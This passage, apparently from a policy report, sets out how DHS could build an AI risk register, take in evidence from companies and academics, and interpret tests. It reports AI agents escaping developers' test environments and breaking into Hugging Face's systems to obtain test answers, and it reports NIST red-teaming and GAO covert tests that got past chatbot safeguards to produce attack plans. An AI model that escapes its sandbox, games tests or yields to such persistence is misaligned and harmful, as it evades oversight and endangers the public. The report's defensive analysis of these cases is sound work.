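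The case also shows that the team must be able to move an incident after filing it, giving a written reason as it would for any other change to the register. Congress has already taken an interest in where such cases belong. Lawmakers cited the break-in when they introduced a bill to let DHS shut down dangerous AI systems, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

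### Persuasion, and the department's own AI

Some risks are hard to categorize. If a foreign government ran thousands of AI accounts that befriended Americans and slowly turned them against an alliance, this would look like an attack using AI, because the government means harm and AI is its tool. But it would be neither a physical attack nor a cyberattack, and it would damage no infrastructure. A commercial chatbot with a political slant is even harder to categorize, because it might shift the opinions of millions of people with no attacker behind it and no fault in the software.

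DHS should track persuasion when a foreign government or terrorist group does it secretly, or when it leads to physical harm, for example because people ignore an evacuation order. It should not track opinions themselves. Americans may lawfully use AI to persuade one another, and a security department that rated their views as a hazard would itself do harm. The register would therefore omit slow changes in public belief, which could matter more than any single campaign.

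Mistakes by the department's own AI are plainly failures when risks are sorted by mechanism, but the components' own checks should handle most of them. Only those that weaken the country's defences belong on the register. A mistake by translation software qualifies if it garbles a tip about a planned bombing, but not if it garbles an asylum applicant's statement. That rule needs an exception for very large harms, because the people DHS harms are part of the homeland too. An error that led officers to wrongly detain thousands of people should go on the register because of the scale of the harm.

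### Wording a risk

The team can file a risk correctly and still be unable to rate it. Many official statements about AI have this form:

> AI-enabled cyberattacks pose a growing threat to critical infrastructure.

Nobody can put a probability on that, because no event would show it to be right or wrong. A repaired version might be:

> Before 1 January 2028, a criminal group uses an AI agent to break into the controls of a US drinking-water utility serving at least 100,000 people, and customers lose safe tap water for more than 24 hours.

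The repaired wording has an actor, an AI capability, a target, a harm and a time frame. The actor matters because criminals who want a ransom may strike this year, whereas a foreign military might hold its access in reserve for a war. For an accident, a cause takes the actor's place, such as a storm unlike any in a forecasting model's data. The team uses the capability to identify which tests of AI models are relevant. The target determines whose defences count, and the harm determines how bad the event would be. Without a time frame the likelihood means little, since an event with a 5 percent chance each year has about a 40 percent chance of happening at least once in ten years.

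The capability is the hardest part to check afterwards, because a utility may never learn whether its intruder used AI. The team should decide in advance how to handle this. It could count an event only if federal investigators conclude that an AI agent carried out most of the steps, and record the rest as unresolved. Some events will also fall just short of a cut-off. A 20-hour loss of water would not count, but it would be strong evidence about the risk and should go into the entry.

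Federal agencies have struggled to assess AI risks fully. GAO found that most of the 17 infrastructure assessments from January 2024 described threats, vulnerabilities and impacts, but only one gave a likelihood and none fully measured the level of risk. Ten did not match any protective measures to the risks they were meant to reduce. The agencies had only 90 days and little past data, and DHS's template did not cover likelihood. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO still found gaps in how it handled likelihood. According to GAO, the recommendation to fix the guidance was still open as of February 2026, and DHS expected to finish by 31 March 2027.

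### A sample entry

A register entry states one risk and includes everything the team needs to rate it, challenge the rating and act on it. The example below is based on the Hugging Face case, but its number, ratings and dates are fictional.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Number and title | F-03: Break-in by an AI agent that nobody instructed to attack |
| Risk | Before 1 January 2028, an AI agent that a US company is testing or using breaks into an infrastructure operator's network without instruction, and the public loses an essential service for more than 24 hours |
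| Category | Failure in the design or use of AI |
| Linked entry | A-01: Break-ins by criminals using AI agents |
| Evidence for | OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 |
| Evidence against | Those agents were after test answers, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models |
| Existing protections | Developers isolate and monitor their tests; operators defend their own networks |
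| Likelihood | 2 percent by the stated date |
| Impact | Serious: a city or region loses a service, with possible injuries |
| Confidence | Low, because it rests on one well-documented case |
| Indicator | Escapes from test environments that developers report each quarter |
| Trigger | An uninstructed agent gets into any infrastructure operator's network |
| Proposed measures | Developers halt a test automatically when an agent reaches the internet (lowers likelihood); operators keep manual controls ready (lowers impact) |
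| Owner | A named official at CISA |
| History | Added 2 November 2026; next review 1 February 2027 |

An indicator is a quantity the team watches because a change in it suggests a change in the risk. A trigger is an event, or a value of an indicator, that requires a report outside the normal schedule. The team has to choose triggers in advance, before anyone has a reason to argue that a particular event doesn't count.

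Evidence against a risk needs its own field because analysts who spend months on a danger tend to collect reasons to worry about it. Analysts also record what each proposed measure would change, a link that was missing from the ten infrastructure assessments. They rate likelihood and impact using one method for the whole register, because otherwise one analyst's "serious" could be another's "moderate".

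### Adding, merging and retiring entries

Adding an entry should be easy. To open one with low confidence, an analyst needs only a believable route from a cause to a harm and one supporting incident, test result or intelligence report. Waiting for several cases would be a mistake with AI. Hugging Face described the break-in as unlike anything it had handled before, so a team that required precedents would have had no entry for it.

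Merging makes sense when two entries would need the same protections and their ratings would rise and fall together. Suppose the register has separate entries for the same kind of AI-assisted attack on each of five ports, each with a 2 percent chance of happening by the stated date. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096,

or almost 10 percent. Listed separately, each might look too unlikely to mention to the Secretary. The team should keep entries apart when the remedies differ, however similar the harm. A blackout caused by an intruder and one caused by faulty software look the same to a household, but different people have to prevent them.

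A year without incidents is a weak reason to close an entry, since attackers may be preparing. When the stated date passes, the team should record whether the event happened and either renew the entry with a new date or close it. The team can also close an entry when AI no longer makes a difference to the risk. If nearly every fraudster uses AI to write messages, AI-written fraud is no longer a separate risk, and the office that already handles fraud should take it over. Closed entries should stay readable so that a later analyst can reopen them.

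These rules will tend to make the register grow, and each entry takes time to maintain. If a proper review of one entry takes two working days each quarter, 60 entries will take 480 days a year, or about a fifth of a ten-person team's working time. Two hundred entries would take nearly three-quarters of it and leave little time to look for new risks. Around 60 is a sensible size for a team of ten, though a team whose entries are more routine could manage more.

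The Secretary will not read 60 entries, so the team has to choose about ten from the full register. If it ranks them only by expected damage, frequent, familiar harms such as fraud would fill the list, while a biological attack with a tiny probability might never appear. Reserving two or three of the ten places for unlikely disasters and for new risks with little evidence would help. Some of these risks will never materialise, and the Secretary should know that when reading about them.

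## What companies and academics can contribute

One indicator in the sample register entry on break-ins by AI agents is how often agents escape from developers' test environments, which DHS cannot measure itself. Agents at OpenAI were reaching the internet by late May 2026, but Hugging Face did not find its intruder until July. In between, DHS had no way of its own to tell that anything was wrong.

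### What outsiders know first

AI companies are the first to learn what a model can do, because they test it before release. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's researchers used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No working system was affected, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. But if power companies had been using HAWK to sign their software updates, DHS would have learned of the danger only when Anthropic chose to disclose it.

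Companies also see what their customers ask for. In August 2025 Anthropic warned that criminals were using AI for extortion, ransomware and North Korean job fraud, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. A company may still have a record of the commands its model wrote, which could show whether AI was behind an attack. CISA's own data usually cannot show this. Companies have these records only for models that run on their own computers, because when an attacker downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer, nobody else has a record.

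Academics and independent researchers often know of a weakness months before they publish it, and sometimes they never get to publish. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's open model Llama, for instance, would share information about joining terrorist groups if asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. A counterterrorism analyst would want to know that right away, but NIST never released the report, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

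### What each channel can carry

| Channel | What it suits | Legal limits |
|---|---|---|
| Open advisory committee | Opinions and published research | Meetings are generally public |
| Exempt advisory committee | Confidential discussion | The Secretary must still announce the committee |
| Threat sharing under the 2015 law | Technical details of cyberattacks and defences | No cover for biological or other non-cyber dangers |
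| Contract with a research centre | Raw data, including company secrets | The contract sets who may see what |
| Staff exchange | Know-how | Secrecy duties to the employer and federal ethics rules |
| Voluntary disclosure | Whatever a company decides to tell | No duty to tell, and no general shield from lawsuits |

A federal agency that sets up a group of outsiders to advise it normally has to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The agency must balance the membership, announce meetings in advance and generally let the public attend. It can close a session to protect classified material or trade secrets, but has to justify this in writing. Congress wanted to stop companies from steering policy in private. But an executive is unlikely to say much about an unreleased model when reporters and competitors may be in the room.

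The Secretary of Homeland Security can avoid this problem by exempting a DHS committee from the 1972 act under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act. The Secretary did this for the committee whose mix of expertise came closest to the one in Objective 3.1.

### The AI Safety and Security Board

Biden's 2023 executive order required DHS to create an AI Safety and Security Board, and Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named its members in late April 2024. Under DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), the board could have up to 35 members, who served two-year terms but could be dismissed by the Secretary at any time. The Secretary chaired the board without a vote. Its only power was to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, including "emergent risks".

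Mayorkas started the AI Safety and Security Board with 22 members. More than half ran companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Delta Air Lines and Northrop Grumman. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board* also lists Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems, and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was the only university researcher. That is little representation for academia, which the board was meant to include, though chief executives could promise the Secretary things that their staff could not.

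The Board was to meet for the first time in early May and then quarterly, according to SecurityInfoWatch. Its initial jobs were to recommend ways of adopting AI safely and to give DHS, infrastructure operators and AI leaders a place to share information about security risks.

Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software company AppOmni, thought the Board could do both well but objected to its membership. In ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, he pointed out that the AI developers on it mostly sold closed models, which customers can use but not download. He argued that they had an incentive to advise against open models "for 'safety reasons'" because that would help their businesses. DHS had promised a balanced membership, but it seems to have meant a mix of industries and professions. People who build open models also know things that the others don't,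 such as how quickly users remove a model's safeguards after downloading it.

The Board's main product was the voluntary framework of November 2024. The Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* reports that Board members had found that companies needed clear guidance. According to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the framework sets out the responsibilities of cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. This was advice from DHS and the Board to industry, whereas Objective 3.1 required information from industry to reach DHS. Members may have told Mayorkas about new dangers in private, but outsiders have no minutes to check because the Board was exempt from the 1972 act.

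The Board probably met no more than three or four times. On 20 January 2025 the acting Secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees, citing "the misuse of resources" (The Hacker News, *DHS Advisory Committee Memberships*, 2025). A letter to the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), called the move "brash and shortsighted" because no replacements were ready. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a Columbia University computer scientist who had worked with two of the committees predicted that new members would tell the department what it wanted to hear.

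Noem then abolished the Board itself, effective 7 March 2025. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) lists seven other bodies that ended the same day. They included an academic partnership council, a science and technology committee, a programme in which government and private analysts worked together, and the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, through which government and infrastructure companies had planned their defences. These terminations removed most of DHS's formal means of hearing from the outsiders named in Objective 3.1.

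Some advisory councils have since returned or been replaced. Noem renewed the Homeland Security Advisory Council, which gives the Secretary strategic advice and follows the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DHS Secretary makes structural changes to the Homeland Security Advisory Council (HSAC)*). In July 2026 CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a successor to the infrastructure council, with four types of council and an initial term of two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Infrastructure companies had meanwhile continued to organise themselves, and nearly 50 of them, in six sectors, now belong to a private alliance that has turned its attention to AI (T&D World, *Cross-Industry Response*).

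These bodies could give a risk team useful evidence about power stations and pipelines, but none was designed for AI developers or university researchers. The simplest fix would be to attach an exempt committee to the risk team, with perhaps a dozen working specialists instead of chief executives, and have it report its dissents as well as its majority view. A later Secretary could abolish it as easily as Noem abolished the Board, so the team should not depend on it alone.

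### Sharing threats under legal protection

The main legal channel for sharing information about cyber threats is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA. The act covers technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address it came from or a sample of the malicious software, and measures to defend against it. A company that shares these in good faith is protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims, and the government cannot release them under public-records laws, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Of 2015 Lapses*. The act also limits how regulators may use the information. Companies used the act when they worked with the FBI against Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted US telecommunications networks, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through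 September* (2026).

The act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since kept it going with short extensions, though it lapsed that autumn and again early in 2026. In February 2026 Congress renewed it retroactively until the end of September, and a stopgap funding bill then extended it into December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The protections are therefore in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December.

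Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal. He wants Congress to add a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Supporters hope to renew the act through the yearly defence bill. The House version would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

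The uncertainty seems to have done less damage than one might expect. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". But he suspected that the uncertainty had discouraged newcomers from starting to share. Newcomers matter a good deal to the risk team because many AI companies are young and have no habit of reporting to the government.

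The act's more basic limitation for AI is that it covers only cyber threats. Daniel thought its definitions could stretch to much of what defenders need, but he wanted an update to cover things like distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model by training its own on that model's answers. Even a broad reading would not cover a company's discovery that its unreleased model gives useful help with a pathogen. An older scheme, which Congress created in 2002 along with DHS, protects information that companies volunteer about the security of critical infrastructure. It does not depend on the 2015 act, so it would be a reasonable fallback for some AI incidents if that act lapsed again.

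A rule that Congress ordered in 2022 will require infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, and to report ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finalizing the rule and then its own target of May 2026, and was aiming for September 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). The rule would not require a developer to report a dangerous ability that it finds in a model in its own laboratory, because the finding is not such an incident.

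### Contracts and exchanges

DHS can also pay for research through centres run by outside organisations, such as the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which the RAND Corporation operates. Federal procurement rules let such a centre see sensitive government and company data that an ordinary contractor could not, and in return it must be free of conflicting interests. An AI company unwilling to give DHS its test records might let a centre examine them under a contract that limits who sees them. The risk team would then receive the centre's findings, and the records would be available if someone challenged a rating. University contracts suit open questions better because academics usually want to publish. DHS and the university need to agree beforehand on what must stay secret.

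Sometimes a company needs knowledge that the government holds. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy agency that looks after nuclear weapons, worked together for a year on software that blocks "concerning" conversations about nuclear technology, according to Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025). The company knew its model, and the agency knew which questions a bomb-maker would ask. Neither could have judged the danger properly alone. The example shows why DHS should include weapons scientists, whom Objective 3.1 left out, in its process.

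Staff exchanges pass on knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which published test results specialists don't believe. The fellowships in the 2020 strategy were meant to do this, but they would face legal limits. A university can lend a researcher to a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but that law does not cover for-profit companies, so an engineer from an AI company would need another arrangement or have to resign and join the government. The engineer would still have to keep the company's secrets. Federal ethics law would also generally bar someone on loan from working on a matter in which their employer had a financial stake, which at DHS might rule out the entries they knew most about.

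Politics can also interfere. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he began leading the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

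### How DHS consulted outsiders about weapons

DHS has used outside experts for at least one AI risk assessment, its 2024 report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Biden's order told the department to consult specialists from the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, universities and independent organisations that test models. Mary Ellen Callahan, who headed the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, thought that the leading AI companies had good intentions on safety but were unsure how to act on them. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that she wanted government, companies and academics to write the guidelines together.

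Her office found that companies took different approaches to safety and that some lacked access to people who understood these weapons. A department can learn this only by talking to several companies and comparing their answers. Based on this finding, DHS proposed weapons training for model testers who passed background checks, and common standards for deciding which model answers are unacceptably dangerous. It also proposed a "safe harbor" that would let companies report hazards in good faith without being punished.

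The consultation had the same weakness that Thacker saw in the Board. The DHS report argued that open models would make it easier for attackers to engineer pathogens, and Axios' *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity* observed that companies selling closed models stand to profit if the government agrees. The argument may well be right, since nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But a Secretary reading the report would want to know how many of the people consulted worked for closed-model companies, and whether any developers of open models disagreed.

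### The cryptography disclosures of late 2026

The best recent example of voluntary disclosure came on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, messages and software updates secure. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to make public and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. NIST's newer standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are not affected.

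A day later, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. Private talks had gone on since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

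The government asked them to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* suggests a narrower request, that only small, tightly defined teams coordinating closely with the NSA should continue. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have since restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They argue, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

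On 2 December the NSA urged organisations that run national security systems to move to the newer standards, and to isolate and monitor any systems they could not fix immediately. In a separate statement with CISA and the White House's cyber director, it said that AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

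Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well here. The government had months to prepare, and the companies did not publish instructions attackers could use. But the companies went to the NSA and CAISI. DHS is responsible for helping water utilities and pipeline operators replace the encryption they rely on, yet in the published accounts it appears only in December, when CISA joined the public statement. CISA may have known much earlier. If it did not, the Secretary lost a summer and autumn of planning. The risk team should have a written agreement under which the NSA and CAISI pass on, within a few days, any company disclosure that bears on infrastructure. Each such disclosure should trigger an unscheduled report.

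Anthropic published its other discoveries that year. It released the attack on HAWK and, at the end of November, four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards. It had shown drafts of the four papers to outside cryptographers. It had also checked whether the main result could threaten real systems and concluded that it could not, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). Such checks are a sensible way to decide what to publish, but they mean that harmless findings are more likely to be published, so a department that relied on published findings would underestimate what AI can do to encryption.

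### Why companies hold back

Protecting the public is the most respectable reason for silence, and it was a good reason in the cryptography case. Other reasons are more self-interested. A company that reports a dangerous ability may be unable to sell the model. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models after scrutiny that it keeps largely secret. Written reports can also be used in court. After California sued OpenAI over its escaped agents, a cautious lawyer at another company might advise engineers to write down as little as possible.

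Customers' privacy also limits what companies can share. Evidence of misuse often consists of private conversations, and federal law on stored communications restricts what some online services may give the government without a court order, except in emergencies that threaten life. Companies can usually describe a pattern of misuse without handing over the conversations, which is enough for most register entries.

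Companies also have to consider investors. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic spent 2026 trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and any company about to go public has a reason to delay bad news by a month or two.

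A safe harbour like the one DHS recommended in 2024 would address companies' fear of punishment. It would need limits, or a careless company could escape the consequences of an accident by reporting it first. One reasonable limit would be to bar the use of the report against the company but let victims sue over the accident with other evidence. The risk team could not offer this protection on its own, because only Congress can bind the courts. But it could promise not to name companies in the Secretary's report unless the name mattered to the decision.

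### Weighing evidence from interested parties

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that it would at first give only trusted testers the model's most powerful functions. An investor could take that as a warning or as an advertisement. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter predicting a growing number of complicated AI-assisted attacks and urging organisations to use AI to fix old weaknesses while they had the chance. They were probably right on both counts, but they also sell the product they recommended.

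Academics have less at stake than companies, but they also face pressure. A researcher who needs early access to a model may hesitate to embarrass the company that grants it, and one whose laboratory depends on company funding may do so without noticing. Government money and politics can have the same effect. People familiar with the 2024 Arlington exercise told *Wired* that NIST withheld the report to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order, which left academics with less to check company statements against.

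The easiest way to address conflicts of interest is to disclose them. Anyone who supplies evidence for the register should state who pays them, whether they own shares in an AI company, and whether a company could veto what they wrote. Each entry should show these statements next to the evidence, so that the person rating the risk sees them. Disclosure does not remove bias, though, and officials who read many such statements may stop paying attention to them.

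Outside experts who advise the government alongside officials can be blunt about a powerful company. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, blamed a Chinese break-in on a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft. Its members lost their seats in the January 2025 dismissals. Rival companies can also give useful evidence about each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, a result it had no commercial reason to invent. But rivals still agree about some things, perhaps including the dangers of open models, so a panel needs members from outside the industry.

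Outsiders who help to decide a rating should be appointed as special government employees, who are supposed to give their own judgement and have to disclose their finances and stay out of matters that affect them. DHS ruled out that status for members of the AI Safety and Security Board. They were all "representative members", a category for people who speak for an organisation or interest. Company employees can appear before the panel as witnesses, who are not expected to be neutral.

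The strongest remedy is to ask for raw data instead of a summary. Suppose a company reports that its model refused 99 percent of 10,000 requests for help with terrorism, which means it answered 100. The records might show that 90 of those answers were to the 100 requests written in Gujarati. The summary would be true, but a team that saw only the percentage would rate the risk far too low, because it wouldn't know that the model answered most of the requests in one language.

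Data are easier to check in some fields than in others. For a complete attack like the one on HAWK, a company can send the code so that anyone can confirm it works, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). For a subtler result, a computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to make sure that the theorem being proved is the one that matters. The public has neither code nor proof for the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026, but Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who has no financial interest in the claim, has confirmed that there is a new and valid discovery. The risk team could ask the NSA whether its own cryptographers have reproduced the result, and base its risk rating on the answer.

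## Testing AI models for evidence of danger

With a company's complete records, the risk team could count the dangerous requests a model had answered, but it couldn't tell whether those answers had put the country in more danger. The answers might repeat what any good library holds, the people who want them might never ask an AI model, or the police might catch anyone who tried to act on them.

### From a test result to a risk

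A test measures a model's capability, meaning what it can do under the conditions the tester chose. To judge the risk, the team also needs to know the model's uplift (how much it adds to what a person could do without it), whether real attackers would use the model, and which defences they would still face if they did.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on those other facts. Suppose that twenty people a year seriously try to plan a certain kind of attack. On their own, 5 percent of them would produce a workable plan, and with AI 15 percent would. One workable plan in ten gets past everything that follows, from buying materials to avoiding the police. Without AI, the expected number of attacks a year is

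20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1,

or one every ten years. If all twenty people used AI the figure would be 0.3, and if only half of them did it would be 0.2. If better policing then stopped all but one plan in twenty, even the 0.3 would fall to 0.15. The tester would report the same 15 percent in every one of these cases.

A modest capability can matter more than an impressive one. Imitating a voice is easy for AI, and criminals already use it to do so. The attack on HAWK required a very capable model but endangered nobody.

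### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users to test whether AI chatbots would help someone plan an attack in the United States. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is planning the Senate hearings on AI, requested the tests, and GAO released the results on 18 November.

GAO used survey and web traffic data to pick the four platforms (Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT), according to MeriTalk (2026). It randomly assigned two platforms to each of two scenarios, an attack with an explosive device meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The developers did not know about the tests. All four platforms resisted at some point, for example by refusing a request or removing information, but the investigators got past the resistance on each one. GAO obtained a plan from each platform in less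 than 12 hours. It has not released its prompts or said which platform produced which plan.

The investigators checked the plans by doing their own research, visiting the sites and interviewing experts. GAO's Kevin Walsh told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed the explosive device would work (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that one platform put roads in the wrong place and another missed high walls that would have hidden the target. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that an attack date did not match any scheduled event. Despite these errors, GAO judged the plans "largely viable".

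That verdict applies to plans on paper. The investigators changed some of their checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. They also wrote the plans themselves, using the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. An attacker without that experience might have produced a less effective plan.

All four companies replied in writing that their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details came from ChatGPT and which from the investigators. It also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered something safer. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, argued that GAO's paid American accounts posed less risk than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror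 plans in test* (2026). This suggests that the company applies looser rules to paying customers in the US, which matters to DHS because a terrorist can also pay for an account.

Anthropic made the most substantial objections. It said that the tests were too few for statistical significance, captured a single point in time, and gave no basis for comparing the platforms. GAO agreed with all three points. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic also asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Because developers don't know about a covert test, the tester sees what any customer would see. The drawback is that the developers cannot repair a weakness until someone shows it to them, so a department that tested covertly should give them its full logs afterwards.

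### How much four successes can prove

GAO ran one test on each of four platforms and succeeded every time. Suppose, to begin with, that every test had the same chance of success, *p*, and that the tests did not affect one another. The chance of four successes in a row is then *p*⁴. To find the lowest *p* that fits the result at 95 percent confidence, set that chance equal to 5 percent:

*p* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47.

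The true success rate could be as low as about 47 percent. To show that the rate was at least 90 percent, GAO would have needed 29 successes without a failure.

Even the 47 percent figure relies on the assumption that the four platforms have the same success rate, which is probably false because their safeguards differ. GAO tested each platform once, and one success in one attempt is compatible, at the same confidence level, with a success rate as low as 5 percent for that platform. For either scenario, with two successes in two attempts, the rate could be as low as about 22 percent. The attempts also may not have been independent, because investigators who had succeeded on one platform may have known better what to try on the next.

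It is also unclear what counted as an attempt. According to FedScoop's summary of an interview with Walsh, GAO sent one company's platform more than 300 prompts. The company counted about a third of the replies as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something safer. A success in this test therefore means that trained investigators got what they wanted within several hours. Someone who gave up after ten minutes would probably have failed, and someone with a week might do better than GAO did.

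These doubts weaken any claim about how often safeguards fail, but they hardly touch the claim that a persistent user can beat them. For that, one success on each platform is enough. An attacker can also choose among platforms, or try them all. If each one gave way only 47 percent of the time, and independently, the chance that at least one of the four would give way is

1 − 0.53⁴ ≈ 0.92.

### Measuring uplift

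GAO did not measure uplift. Anthropic complained that the investigators had no baseline, meaning no group that planned the same attacks without AI. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. Yet GAO's summary states that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms put it together "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The claim about speed is quite likely true, but GAO had no comparison group to test it, so a risk team could not use it to say whether AI makes planning five or fifty times faster.

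Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised trial, in which some volunteers get an AI model, the others get only the internet, and both groups attempt the same task. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the difficulties of such trials and possible solutions. An obvious difficulty is that small trials give imprecise results. Suppose that 12 of 40 volunteers (30 percent) complete a task with AI, and 8 of 40 (20 percent) complete it without. AI seems to add 10 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly minus 9 to plus 29 points, so the AI might have had no effect or even made volunteers less likely to succeed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group.

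Other difficulties are particular to AI. Developers may replace the model before the researchers finish the analysis. The comparison group has to work without AI, which is difficult now that ordinary search engines include it. Researchers can't let volunteers build a weapon, so the trial has to substitute a harmless task, such as writing a plan or growing a safe organism, and a volunteer's success at that task is weaker evidence of danger than it looks.

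Few tests of AI models address any of this. NIST observes that many evaluations lack a relevant human or other non-AI baseline, and that some report results without error bars. On 24 November it opened a draft guide to measuring uplift for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration now tells agencies to use in place of AI. Comments close on 22 February 2027, so DHS could adopt the final method some time next year at the earliest.

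Tests of this kind also reveal little about who would use a model to do harm, and developers have better evidence on that. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had shut down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A few cases from one company don't show how common such attempts are, and some of the scientists may have had innocent aims. But the cases do show that real people have sought this kind of help, which no laboratory test can show.

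GAO said that an attack's success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms had supplied. Walsh made the same point to Cybernews, saying that a chatbot can't go to the shop for you. He expects this to change as AI agents learn to carry out plans as well as write them. A chatbot can plan a holiday today, he said, and an agent may soon book it. The country is now protected partly because an attacker has to do some tasks in person. If agents take over those tasks, a plan of the same quality will be more dangerous.

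The companies are another defence if they notice a suspicious customer in time. In GAO's tests, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

### The classified cyber benchmark

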